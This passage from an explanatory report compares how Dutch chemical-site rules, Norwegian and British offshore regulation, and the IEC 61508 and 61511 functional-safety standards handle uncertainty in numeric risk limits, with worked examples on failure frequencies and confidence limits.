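The prescribed method consists of a rulebook and Safeti-NL, a program supplied by the company DNV. The rulebook was developed from the Purple Book, a 1999 guide to chemical risk assessment, and its successor, RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2009). The regulations specify which version of the rulebook and the program an analyst must use.

For a site that stores ammonia under pressure, for example, the rules reduce everything that can go wrong with a tank to two or three model scenarios, partly because failure data are too sparse for a finer division. The two largest are sudden failure of the pressure vessel and loss of its whole contents within ten minutes. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2011), a government letter to parliament, gives each a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

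The analyst enters the site boundary, the tank and its scenarios, and selects a weather station. Safeti-NL then models how the ammonia escapes and spreads over flat, empty ground. The release lasts at most 30 minutes, on the assumption that someone will have intervened by then. The rules treat ammonia as purely toxic because it does not ignite readily, so this example needs no ignition probability. A formula converts the dose one metre above the ground into a probability of death. The risk at any point is the sum over all scenarios:

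location-specific risk = Σ (frequency of scenario × probability that it kills a person at that point)

Averaged over wind directions and weather, a person at a certain house might die in 8% of sudden failures and 4% of ten-minute releases (these percentages are invented). Leaving out smaller leaks, one tank contributes:

(5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.08) + (5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.04) = 6 × 10⁻⁸ per year

With ten such tanks, the risk at the house is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the limit, but with twenty it rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and exceeds it. The program repeats the calculation across the map and draws a contour where the total equals 10⁻⁶.

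The authority compares this result with the limit, without an uncertainty range. If the prescribed frequencies were medians of a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, and the same error affected all ten tanks, the mean risk at the house would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and the 95th percentile 6 × 10⁻⁶. The site would fail under NASA's rule of using the mean, and under a percentile rule, but it passes under the Dutch rule.

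### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

In 2001 RIVM compared Dutch risk calculations by several consultancies and found that the results still differed despite the Purple Book. A European project, ASSURANCE, investigated such differences in more detail from 1998 to 2001.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams, from organisations such as HSE, DNV and the Dutch research institute TNO, analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for up to 100 tonnes each, terminals for ships and trucks, and a pipeline. All the teams received the same documents and could question the staff, but each used its own methods. Six estimated accident frequencies, and the seventh counted safety barriers instead.

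The first estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. The organisers then specified some details of the plant, such as pipe lengths and the number of truck deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

| Event | First estimates, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | With common assumptions, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
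| One of the ten pressurised tanks ruptures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |

Most of the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe came from different assumptions about the plant. The teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year while another assumed 8,000. Common assumptions did not reduce the disagreement about the pressurised tanks, because the teams used different failure rates. Some used different databases, and others took different numbers from the same database. The team with the highest figure for the unloading arm divided the failure into four causes, found data for only one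 and guessed the other three, which made up most of the total.

The teams also disagreed about consequences. Some assumed that a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank would release all the ammonia at once. Others assumed that the ammonia would stay inside the surrounding concrete wall, and one team assumed only a partial failure of the roof. For a spill from a ship onto water, the teams' assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

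Five teams produced risk contours that could be compared. The average radius of the 10⁻⁶ contour ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the largest enclosed area was about four times the smallest. A house 1,200 metres from the plant would have met the Dutch limit according to three teams and broken it according to two. The radius of the 10⁻⁵ contour ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

Lauridsen and colleagues attribute much of the spread to analysts' choices and judgement rather than to gaps in science. Some of it came from the exercise itself, because the teams visited the site only once and had limited contact with its staff. Nearly all the teams that estimated frequencies agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. That fits Gerstenmaier's view of risk figures for spacecraft, but a ranking is not enough to show whether a site meets a limit of 10⁻⁶.

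Asking each team for a 95th percentile would probably not have solved the problem. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which the teams' own error ranges were much narrower than the differences between their results. A team's error range may leave out choices that the team has no doubts about but another team would have made differently.

### Fixing the method

In 2006 the Dutch government chose Safeti-NL as the single program for these calculations, and in 2008 it made the program and the Bevi manual mandatory. RIVM gives two reasons for standardising: different analysts would produce more similar results, and arguments about the method would take place nationally instead of in every permit case.

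The fixed method also prevents an operator from choosing an analysis for its favourable result. One ASSURANCE team put the plant's 10⁻⁶ contour at 820 metres and another put it at 1,676, so with a free choice of team, the owner could have hired the first and opponents the second.

Under Bevi, analysts could depart from the method on certain conditions. RIVM now says the legislation offers no way to use different failure frequencies or other software. Analysts still have some discretion where the rulebook offers options or does not cover a situation, but they have to justify their choices.

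### Errors shared by every permit

Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013) argue in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* that the prescribed failure rate for pressure vessels is too low, which would make the calculated risk too low at every site that has one. They wrote as members of the Hazardous Substances Council, which advised the Dutch government. They traced the rate to three studies from 1969 to 1975, which mainly concerned steam vessels. Around 1980, a Dutch pilot study reduced the resulting figure by at least a factor of ten without thoroughly explaining why.

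The council members tested how much such an error would matter at a liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) filling station, where the main danger is that a road tanker bursts while unloading and its contents form a fireball. With the prescribed frequency, the 10⁻⁶ contour lay 50 metres from the filling point. Raising the frequency by 50% moved the contour to 100 metres, and raising it tenfold moved it to 190 metres. Van Xanten and colleagues call the method's robustness "artificially high", because the results agree only as long as nobody is allowed to change the inputs.

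Other parts of the method overstate the risk. For a fireball from a large tanker, the Dutch formula predicts that more than half of the people within 200 metres would die, compared with 130 metres under HSE's formula and 70 metres under another. The calculation of location-specific risk also assumes that a person is outdoors all day and night, although residents are indoors for about 90% of their time at home. This assumption is not cautious for gas-cloud explosions, where the method gives people indoors a higher chance of dying than people outdoors because buildings collapse.

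The method also leaves out sabotage and later deaths from cancer, and it leaves out floods and earthquakes if the site follows good practice. Because some of its errors overstate the risk and others understate it, the result is neither a best estimate nor reliably cautious.

In its 2011 letter, the government replied that the higher failure rates used in Britain were also questionable, and that uncertain data could make a calculated risk too high or too low. It added that studies had found broadly similar safety distances in Britain, France and Belgium. RIVM and INERIS's *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* also found considerable similarity between Dutch and French results for a fictitious depot, despite significant differences in method. This agreement suggests that Dutch residents are about as well protected as people in neighbouring countries. It is weaker evidence that the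 failure rates are right, because errors in failure rates and lethality can offset each other.

RIVM's 2026 note describes the method's limitations but gives no numerical range for the result. According to the note, the method can be used to set zoning distances uniformly, but not to calculate precisely what would happen at a particular building or how much a protective screen would help. The 10⁻⁶ figure is therefore more useful for deciding how far apart houses and tanks should be than for predicting how often people will die.

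### Correcting the method and rewarding safer sites

A central method allows the state to correct an error everywhere at once, but a correction can raise the calculated risk at existing homes above the limit. Bevi gave authorities three years to act if the risk calculated with a revised method was above 10⁻⁵ at a vulnerable building, and five years if it was above 10⁻⁶. In 2011 the government planned to change the software and inputs at most once every five years, to keep planning decisions stable.

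RIVM publishes updated versions as knowledge improves, but the ministry delays making some of the changes mandatory because of their effect on land use. An older version can therefore still determine whether a site complies after a newer one has been published. Even a mandatory new version may not apply to everyone. According to Staatscourant (2024), operators of some existing pipelines may keep calculations made with the 2020 rules as long as the pipeline's operation does not change, so two identical pipelines can have different calculated risks because of their age.

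The calculation gives individual sites little credit for being safer than average. RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module I* (2020) assumes good safety management, and a company with excellent management may not use lower failure frequencies. A company with poor management does not have to use higher ones, although RIVM warns that the result is then unreliable. The 2020 rules did let analysts propose other frequencies for equipment beyond the state of the art, such as special heat-resistant coatings, if they supported the proposal with case histories or a fault-tree analysis.

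Credit more often comes through a change in the rules for a whole industry. In 2005 LPG companies agreed to fit heat-resistant coatings to their road tankers. The government would reduce the required distances between filling stations and new buildings only once the law guaranteed the coatings' effect. Another such adjustment lowers the prescribed failure frequency of an underground LPG tank to reflect its lower fireball risk. The tank's frequency is therefore lower than that of an underground tank holding a non-flammable gas, which the government conceded is hard to justify from the causes of failure.

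As in Britain, a separate duty makes safety less dependent on the calculation. Dutch permits require the best available techniques, whether or not they lower the calculated risk. An operator may therefore have to install a safety system that does not move the risk contour.

### Flood defences and new evidence

The Dutch flood standards, in force since 2017, also set numeric limits. For each stretch of dike, Omgevingsweb's *Geconsolideerde versie Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* gives a maximum permissible yearly probability that the dike fails and causes a flood with deaths or substantial economic damage. Engineers can account for their lack of knowledge in this single probability by averaging over it.

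Suppose assessors think a weak layer of soil is as likely as not to run under a dike. The dike's annual probability of failure would be 1 in 1,000 with the layer and 1 in 100,000 without it. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which exceeds an illustrative limit of 1 in 3,000. If drilling then showed that the layer was absent, the dike would pass without any building work. The owner of an ammonia tank who paid for an equally informative inspection would still have to enter the prescribed failure frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year in the risk calculation.

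## From numeric criteria to stated uncertainty: offshore oil and gas

Dutch authorities get uniform results by ignoring most of what an operator knows about its own site. Norway's offshore safety regulator instead lets oil companies choose their own methods and set most of their own numeric limits. Since 2015, its guidance has treated lack of knowledge as part of the risk.

### The cut-off of one in 10,000 years

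In 1981 the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, then the safety regulator, published guidelines for evaluating new platform designs. They required that an accident not destroy a platform's main safety functions before people could escape. These functions include the load-bearing structure, the escape routes and the area where people shelter. For each type of accident, such as a blowout, a fire or a ship collision, designers could disregard the rarest cases as long as the total probability that those cases would disable any one function was no more than about 10⁻⁴ per year. The directorate wanted the best available estimate of this probability and regarded the 10⁻⁴ figure as an order of magnitude, because data were scarce.

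The method the directorate adopted, which *Careful safety evaluation identifies fire hazards on offshore facilities* describes, uses accident probabilities to work out how large an accident the design has to allow for. Suppose explosions happen on a platform F times a year, and that the yearly frequency of explosions stronger than p bar is F × exp(−p / 0.2). (This curve is invented.) The designer finds the pressure at which that frequency falls to 10⁻⁴ and builds the blast wall to withstand it:

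p = 0.2 × ln(F / 10⁻⁴)

| Estimate of F that the designer uses | F per year | Pressure the wall must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Median, with the assumed chance of ignition halved | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.32 bar |
| Median | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.46 bar |
| Mean, if the error factor is 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.66 bar |
| 95th percentile, if the error factor is 10 | 1 × 10⁻² | 0.92 bar |

The required strength of the wall depends on the compliance statistic. Using the 95th percentile instead of the median doubles the design pressure. Halving one uncertain input lowers the design pressure by 30%.

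As with failure conditions on aircraft, the cut-off applies to each type of accident separately. A platform exposed to eight types, each exactly at the cut-off, could lose a given safety function about once in 1,250 years.

In the 1990s Norway also made operators set their own risk acceptance criteria, the Norwegian term for upper limits on tolerable risk. The duty follows from the principle of internal control, which makes the company that runs a hazardous activity responsible for controlling it. *On the use of risk acceptance criteria* (Aven and Vinnem, 2005) reports a common view that a risk analysis could not be meaningful without such criteria, and that they played a more active role in Norway than in Britain.

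### The numbers still in force

The safety regulator became a separate body, the Petroleum Safety Authority, in 2004. In 2024 it changed its name to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil, as the Norwegian Shipowners' Association's *AOC handbook* (2024) notes. The regulations listed as current in 2026 in Havtil's *PDFs of regulations* date from 1 January 2025.

They contain two kinds of numeric criterion. The first is the operator's own. Under the Management Regulations, in Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, operators "shall set acceptance criteria for major accident risk and for environmental risk". They need criteria for:

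- everyone on the facility, and any groups of workers at particular risk
- loss of the main safety functions
- acute pollution
- harm to third parties.

The guideline to the section calls a criterion "an upper limit for what is considered an acceptable risk level", but gives no figure and does not say which estimate must meet it. An operator might, for example, allow at most 10 deaths per 100 million hours people spend on board. Someone offshore for a third of the year spends about 2,900 hours there, so at this limit, their yearly risk of death would be about 1 in 3,400.

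The state sets the second kind of criterion, a binding version of the old cut-off. Under *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance* of Havtil's Facilities Regulations, accidental or environmental loads with a yearly likelihood of 10⁻⁴ or more "shall not result in loss of a main safety function". This section also doesn't specify which statistic to use when judging compliance.

According to the guideline in Havtil's *§ 11 Risk reduction principles*, operators must meet the criteria regardless of cost. They must then reduce the risk further unless the cost is significantly disproportionate to the reduction, a test close to Britain's ALARP. If they do not know enough about a solution's effects, they must choose one that reduces the uncertainty.

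### A new definition of risk

These criteria all remained in place in 2015, when the definition of risk in the guideline to the Framework Regulations changed from "a combination of probability and consequence" to "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty". In *Clarification of the risk concept*, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway described the change as a clarification that "imposes no new requirements".

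Petroleumstilsynet's *Risikobegrepet i petroleumsvirksomheten* (2016), a memorandum from the same regulator, explains the reasons. Inspectors had seen companies conclude that they had no reason to invest in further safety because they met their criteria by a good margin. Meeting a numeric criterion sometimes looked like a goal in itself. The regulator added that a calculation of major accident risk will always show a low probability, very serious consequences and almost unlimited uncertainty, and that everyone knows this before the analysis starts.

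One of its examples is a bet with a stranger in the street. The player wins 6,000 kroner if a die shows one to five, and pays 24,000 if it shows six. With a fair die, the player gains 1,000 kroner on average. But the five-in-six chance of winning does not show whether the die is fair, whether the money is real or whether the stranger has accomplices waiting to steal the player's wallet.

### What an operator puts beside the probability

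Havtil's binding text, *§ 17 Risk analyses and emergency preparedness assessments*, requires "necessary assessments" of sensitivity and uncertainty. The regulator's slides, *Prinsipper for risikostyring*, add that an analysis must make its conditions, assumptions and limits clear, and they treat assessing uncertainty as the same thing as assessing strength of knowledge.

NORSOK Z-013, an industry standard that experts from employers, unions and government revised in 2024, contains the detail. Heide (2024), in *Revidert NORSOK Z-013 Risiko- og beredskapsvurdering*, explained on behalf of the regulator, Havtil, that operators do not have to use the standard but must achieve at least the level of safety it gives. Under the standard and the guidance from Havtil and the industry, an assessment has roughly five steps.

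1. **Give the probability and what it depends on.** The industry association's report, Norwegian Oil and Gas' *Black Swans* (2017), uses the example of a large leak on one installation next year. Statistics from other installations suggest 2 in 100. The analyst judges how relevant they are and settles on 5 in 100. The result is written P(A|K), the probability of the leak A given the background knowledge K, because another analyst with other knowledge could reasonably give another figure.

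2. **Rate the strength of that knowledge.** Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund (2025), in *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap*, list the standard's criteria: how reliable the data are, how far experts agree, how accurate the models are and how much the assumptions simplify.

3. **Test every assumption.** For each one, the analyst considers how much the result would change if it were wrong, how likely it is to be wrong and how strong the knowledge behind it is. Suppose the yearly probability that a leak destroys the escape routes is 5 × 10⁻⁵ if a valve shuts within a minute, and 10⁻³ if it does not. The result then depends heavily on the valve, and the assumption is critical unless there are strong grounds for expecting the valve to work.

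4. **Search for surprises.** Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Integrated and unified risk management in the petroleum industry* (2018) asks companies to look especially for what others in the organisation or the industry know and the analysts do not. Before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, for example, its crew had several times been slow to detect fluid entering the well, once just over a month earlier. Nobody passed the lessons to the parts of the company that needed them.

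5. **Describe what the facility cannot handle.** The association, now called Offshore Norge, recommended this in Offshore Norge's *Formålstjenlige risikoanalyser* (2015). Decision-makers should learn which events the chosen design would cope with and which it would not, as well as the assumptions and knowledge behind the assessment.

The regulator's 2018 memorandum also summarises the industry's rule for when a criterion counts as met. The estimated probability must either be within the criterion and be based on strong knowledge, or be within it "by a big margin" and be based on knowledge that is not weak.

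| Strength of knowledge | Estimate just within the criterion | Estimate well within the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Met | Met |
| Neither strong nor weak | Not met | Met |
| Weak | Not met | Not met |

The top two rows work much like a percentile rule, which also requires more margin when knowledge is poorer, but nobody has put a number on "big". The bottom row has no counterpart in a percentile rule, where a low enough median will always pass. With weak knowledge, the company must apply the cautionary principle by reducing the risk and the uncertainty or not going ahead. The memorandum is not part of the regulations, however, so an inspector could not enforce this rule.

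### The case against passing on one number

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, made most of the case for the change with Jan Erik Vinnem and other colleagues. Aven and Vinnem argued in 2005 that fixed criteria lead engineers to focus on meeting the limit instead of finding the best overall solution. They proposed a regime without predefined limits, in which companies would judge safety measures by their cost-effectiveness in a broad sense.

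One objection is that a company that needs a figure below 10⁻⁴ can keep adjusting the analysis until it gets one. In the blast-wall example, a more optimistic ignition probability makes a weaker wall acceptable. The regulator evidently took this objection seriously. In 2020 it wanted the revised standard to stop companies from "analysing themselves away from" the loads a platform has to withstand, and in 2024 Heide asked users not to look for loopholes that would let them accept poorer designs.

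A probability also hides the quality of the knowledge behind it. *Black Swans*, to which Aven was a key contributor, compares a 50% chance of heads, which rests on very strong knowledge, with a 50% chance of a terrorist attack, which may rest on almost none. Averaging deals with some of this. If there is a 10% chance that the valve in the earlier example fails to shut in time, the mean probability of losing the escape routes is 1.45 × 10⁻⁴, and a design that seemed to meet the limit exceeds it. Aven's school would answer that the 10% also depends on background knowledge, which may be just as weak.

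*Black Swans* treats a probability as an analyst's degree of belief and holds that no true probability exists, even for a die. This view helps explain why Norway did not adopt a 95th percentile. If no true accident rate exists, analysts cannot be 95% confident that it lies below some value. NASA and the NRC get their percentiles by assuming that a true rate exists and that analysts are uncertain about it.

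*Implementing an uncertainty-based risk conceptualisation in the context of environmental risk assessment* (2019) reviews the industry's 2007 guideline on oil spills. For each square of sea, the guideline's method multiplies the frequency of a spill by the chance that oil arrives and the chance that it then does a given amount of damage. The guideline describes the results as best estimates and requires any simplification to err on the safe side, much like a British cautious best estimate. But it offers no way to assess how far each assumption biases the result, so the degree of caution is hidden. An operator that exceeds the criterion with this method goes on to a more detailed and less conservative one. This saves effort on low-risk projects, but it also means that an operator that fails the test recalculates more leniently before making the design safer.

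The regulator extends the criticism to cost-benefit analysis. Its example is a valve on the seabed that can cut off a pipeline from a platform. The lack of such valves was one reason the 1988 fire on the British platform Piper Alpha became so serious. The valves are expensive and, judging by the statistics, will seldom be needed, so many projects leave them out. The regulator does not insist on the valve, but it does not accept a comparison of expected costs and benefits as enough to justify leaving it out. The company also has to consider the worst case and how much it knows about the probability.

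*Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012), which Aven wrote with Eirik Abrahamsen, argues on economic grounds that regulators should set the limits instead of companies. A large oil spill or explosion harms people who have no share in the company's profits, so a company that weighs only its own gains and losses will choose a looser limit than society would. The argument fits pollution best, since fishermen and coastal towns bear much of the damage. It is hard to reconcile with Aven's doubts about criteria in general, unless it is read as saying only that companies should not set the limits if there must be limits. Norway has followed this advice only for the main safety functions.

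### What numbers still do

Numeric criteria have defenders, including the regulator. By 1990 the Petroleum Directorate saw a very clear difference between platforms built before and after risk analysis began in 1981. Its successor's 2016 memorandum still recommends quantitative criteria for getting a sense of proportion, setting priorities and comparing designs. A numeric limit also makes design disagreements more specific. An engineer who wants a stronger wall can show that the calculated load exceeds the limit, and a manager who disagrees has to say which input is wrong.

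Ratings of knowledge are much harder to check than calculations, which an inspector can rerun. Given the same leak data, one competent team may rate its knowledge as strong and another as moderate, and under the industry's rule that difference can decide whether the platform passes. The company that wants the platform to pass also does the rating. If analysts adjust ignition probabilities to get under a limit, nothing stops them from overstating the strength of their evidence too. Analysts may also overrate their knowledge in good faith, as the teams did in the exercise before ASSURANCE, when they gave error ranges that were too narrow.

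The written reasons partly remedy this, because a reviewer who can't verify that "strong" is justified can still see that it is based on ten years of data from a different kind of platform.

### How companies have used the definition

Standal, Holen and colleagues (2023), in *An uncertain risk concept?*, interviewed 12 risk professionals in four Norwegian oil and gas companies. Some thought that probability and consequence already covered uncertainty, and one described quantification as estimation and uncertainty as guesswork. Most thought uncertainty was separate and needed its own description. The interviewees had no shared understanding of uncertainty, and one said that what counts as uncertain depends on who is in the room.

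Several interviewees saw no practical effect. Most reported small changes, mainly a qualitative description of assumptions added to the same quantitative analysis. One manager recalled that readers used to have to search a report for its assumptions. The interviewees also found it easier to tell decision-makers about uncertainty without seeming vague, because they could point to the regulator's definition.

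This evidence is modest because the companies' own contacts passed on the invitations, and nobody compared analyses from before and after 2015 or checked whether any design had changed. Standal and colleagues discuss the suggestion in Røyksund and Engen's *Making sense of a new risk concept in the Norwegian petroleum regulations* (2020) that the definition may only have formalized what good analysts already did.

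The standard adopted the regulator's definition of risk in 2024, nine years after the regulator introduced it. The previous version, from 2010, defined risk in terms of probability and did not define uncertainty. The 2024 version also puts less weight on acceptance criteria and drops the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. It offers simplified methods for familiar designs. For instance, a designer can take the explosion load from a ready-made method if the area is naturally ventilated, contains only natural gas and is within set dimensions. Otherwise, the designer needs a fuller analysis.

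Sandøy (2024), in *NORSOK Z-013:2024*, describes one group of users who prefer simplified methods and a qualitative description of the risk, and another who prefer a fully probabilistic analysis that the operator updates regularly. The standard accommodates both. It also changes how analysts count losses of the main safety functions, by applying the test to individual fire areas instead of the larger main areas. The 10⁻⁴ limit stays the same but the calculation changes, as can happen under the Dutch rules.

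The most important omission for this limit, identified by Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues, is guidance on what an analyst should mean by a probability. The standard says only that it can express uncertainty, variation or belief. The probability of losing a main safety function therefore has no standard interpretation, even though the methods for calculating it are increasingly uniform. Standard Norge's *NORSOK Z-013:2024* (2024) also excludes the setting of acceptance criteria from its scope, so it does not help with the limits themselves.

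### The British limits

Britain rebuilt its offshore safety regime after the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people, many from smoke while they waited in the accommodation block to be rescued. The public inquiry led to a requirement for safety cases, in which the operator sets out the major hazards and shows that it controls them. HSE must accept the safety case before the installation can operate. Regulations from 2015 now govern the system.

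HSE uses two numeric limits. The first is its usual limit on a worker's risk of death, 1 in 1,000 per year. The second covers the temporary refuge, where people shelter while they decide whether to evacuate. Accidents that make the refuge unusable before the end of the time it is designed to last should happen no more than about once in 1,000 years. The ALARP duty still applies when risks are below both limits. The industry's own guide, Oil & Gas UK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), covers decisions about design, operation and decommissioning.

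| Criterion | Who sets the number | Limit | Estimate compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway: loss of a main safety function | The state | 10⁻⁴ per year for each type of accident | Best available estimate in 1981; now unspecified |
| Norway: risk to personnel | The operator | Varies | Unspecified; the operator also describes the strength of knowledge |
| Norway: acute pollution | The operator | Varies | Best estimate with cautious simplifications, under the 2007 industry guideline |
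| Britain: individual risk | HSE | 10⁻³ per year | Cautious best estimate |
| Britain: loss of the temporary refuge | HSE | About 10⁻³ per year for all accidents together | Cautious best estimate |

The Norwegian limit for safety functions applies to each type of accident separately, while the British limit for the refuge, which is ten times higher, covers all accidents together. A Norwegian shelter area exposed to ten types of accident, each just under the 10⁻⁴ limit, would therefore be lost about as often as a British refuge at its limit.

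## Confidence limits on failure-rate data: IEC 61508 and railway signalling

On an offshore platform, sensors, computers and valves shut off a leak automatically. Such systems come under IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's base standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for oil, gas and chemical plants. Unlike the Norwegian and British offshore limits, both standards state confidence levels as percentages. These percentages mostly apply to the failure rates of components, and none applies to the risk to people.

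### Four safety integrity levels

An engineer first works out how much a safety function has to reduce a risk. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text by Lundteigen, gives the example of a tank that would exceed its design pressure once every five years without protection. If the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, the protection has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail on at most 1 in 2,000 of the occasions when it is needed. This is a probability of failure on demand of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

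IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure is the average probability of failure on demand for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
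| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank needs a SIL 3 function, or a SIL 2 function combined with another kind of protection. Lundteigen notes that this calculation includes no margin for uncertainty. If the pressure would actually exceed the limit twice a year, ten times as often as the engineer assumed, a function that exactly meets its target will fail to prevent this once in 1,000 years. Higher confidence in the sensor and valve failure rates would not reveal the engineer's error.

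### What the clauses require

Clause 7.4.9.5 of IEC 61508 Part 2 requires failure-rate data to have a confidence level of at least 70%. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, this means a one-sided upper limit in practice.

IEC 61508 has a stricter clause for engineers who want to use fewer backups. The standard sets a minimum number of dangerous faults that each part of a safety function must be able to survive, and offers two ways to find it. Under Route 1H, the minimum depends on how well engineers understand the device and on what share of its failures are safe or quickly detected. Under Route 2H, the minimum does not depend on those properties, but engineers must use failure rates from field experience with similar devices in similar conditions. In Lundteigen's example, a SIL 2 function needs two pressure transmitters under Route 1H but only one under Route 2H.

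In return, Route 2H requires engineers to improve the system until their calculations show, with more than 90% confidence, that it meets its target failure measure (clause 7.4.4.3.3, as summarised in *Uncertainties in Reliability Calculations According to IEC 61508 & 61511 Standards*, Boiteau, Doux and colleagues, 2016). This works like a percentile rule applied to one safety function rather than a whole plant.

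Few manufacturers can easily supply the data. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification firm exida that 30 million operating hours in at least ten applications would be enough. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours, and a change to their software or hardware might invalidate the record.

IEC 61511 is less prescriptive. Clause 11.9.4 requires engineers to assess the uncertainty in reliability data and take it into account, and Boiteau and colleagues describe two methods the standard proposes. Engineers can replace the mean of each input with its 70% upper confidence limit. Alternatively, they can give each input a probability distribution, simulate the whole system and take a conservative value from the result, such as the 90th percentile. Boiteau and colleagues add that engineers rarely meet the requirement to account for uncertainty.

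These clauses come from the current editions. IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1, with a 2017 amendment, and the published edition of IEC 61508-2 dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508-2 closed on 13 November 2026, but that edition is still in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new series. IEC's list of significant changes to Part 2 includes diagnostics and common-cause failures but not confidence levels.

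### Calculating the upper limit

Suppose that identical devices run for a total of T hours and r of them fail. If the failure rate is a constant λ, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT. The upper limit at confidence C is the rate λ_U at which r or fewer failures would have a probability of only 1 − C:

Σ exp(−λ_U T) × (λ_U T)ᵏ / k! = 1 − C, summed over k = 0 to r

There is a shortcut for solving this. Seeing r or fewer failures in T hours is the same event as waiting longer than T hours for failure number r + 1. That waiting time, multiplied by 2λ, follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(r + 1) degrees of freedom. Therefore:

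λ_U = χ²(C; 2(r + 1)) / 2T

Here χ²(C; n) is the value that a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom has probability C of being below.

Two failures in 10 million hours give an observed rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The 70% point of the chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom is 7.23, and the 90% point is 10.64. Dividing each by 20 million hours gives a 70% limit of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a 90% limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

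The gap between the limit and the observed rate depends only on the number of failures. In the table, T is again the total operating time.

| Failures | Observed rate | Bayesian mean with a flat prior | 70% limit | 90% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/T | 1.2/T | 2.3/T |
| 1 | 1/T | 2/T | 2.4/T | 3.9/T |
| 2 | 2/T | 3/T | 3.6/T | 5.3/T |
| 10 | 10/T | 11/T | 12.5/T | 15.4/T |
| 100 | 100/T | 101/T | 106/T | 114/T |

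With one failure on record, a manufacturer has to use more than twice the observed rate. With a hundred, the penalty is only 6%.

### When the integrity level changes

The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024) gives a formula for converting a failure rate, λ, into a probability of failure on demand. If a fault stays hidden until the next test, and tests are τ hours apart, a device that fails between tests is out of action for half the interval on average. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore approximately λτ/2.

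If all the failures in the example are dangerous and hidden, the level depends on both the confidence limit and the time between tests.

| Time between tests | With the observed rate | With the 70% limit | With the 90% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |
| 6 months | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) |
| 1 year | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 1.6 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) | 2.3 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) |
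| 5 years | 4.4 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) | 7.9 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) | 1.2 × 10⁻² (SIL 1) |

With yearly tests, using the 70% confidence limit instead of the observed rate lowers the device from SIL 3 to SIL 2. Testing every six months restores SIL 3 and also makes the device safer, because hidden faults do not last as long. At 90% confidence, SIL 3 would require tests about every five months. These levels are based only on the calculation, and under Route 2H a SIL 3 function also needs at least one backup, however low the calculated probability.

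### Adding and multiplying the limits

A safety function needs a sensor, a computer and a valve, and often several of each. If the failure of any one part disables the function, the engineer adds the parts' failure probabilities. Adding many 70% limits gives a total with much more than 70% confidence, as with percentile limits on the phases of a space mission.

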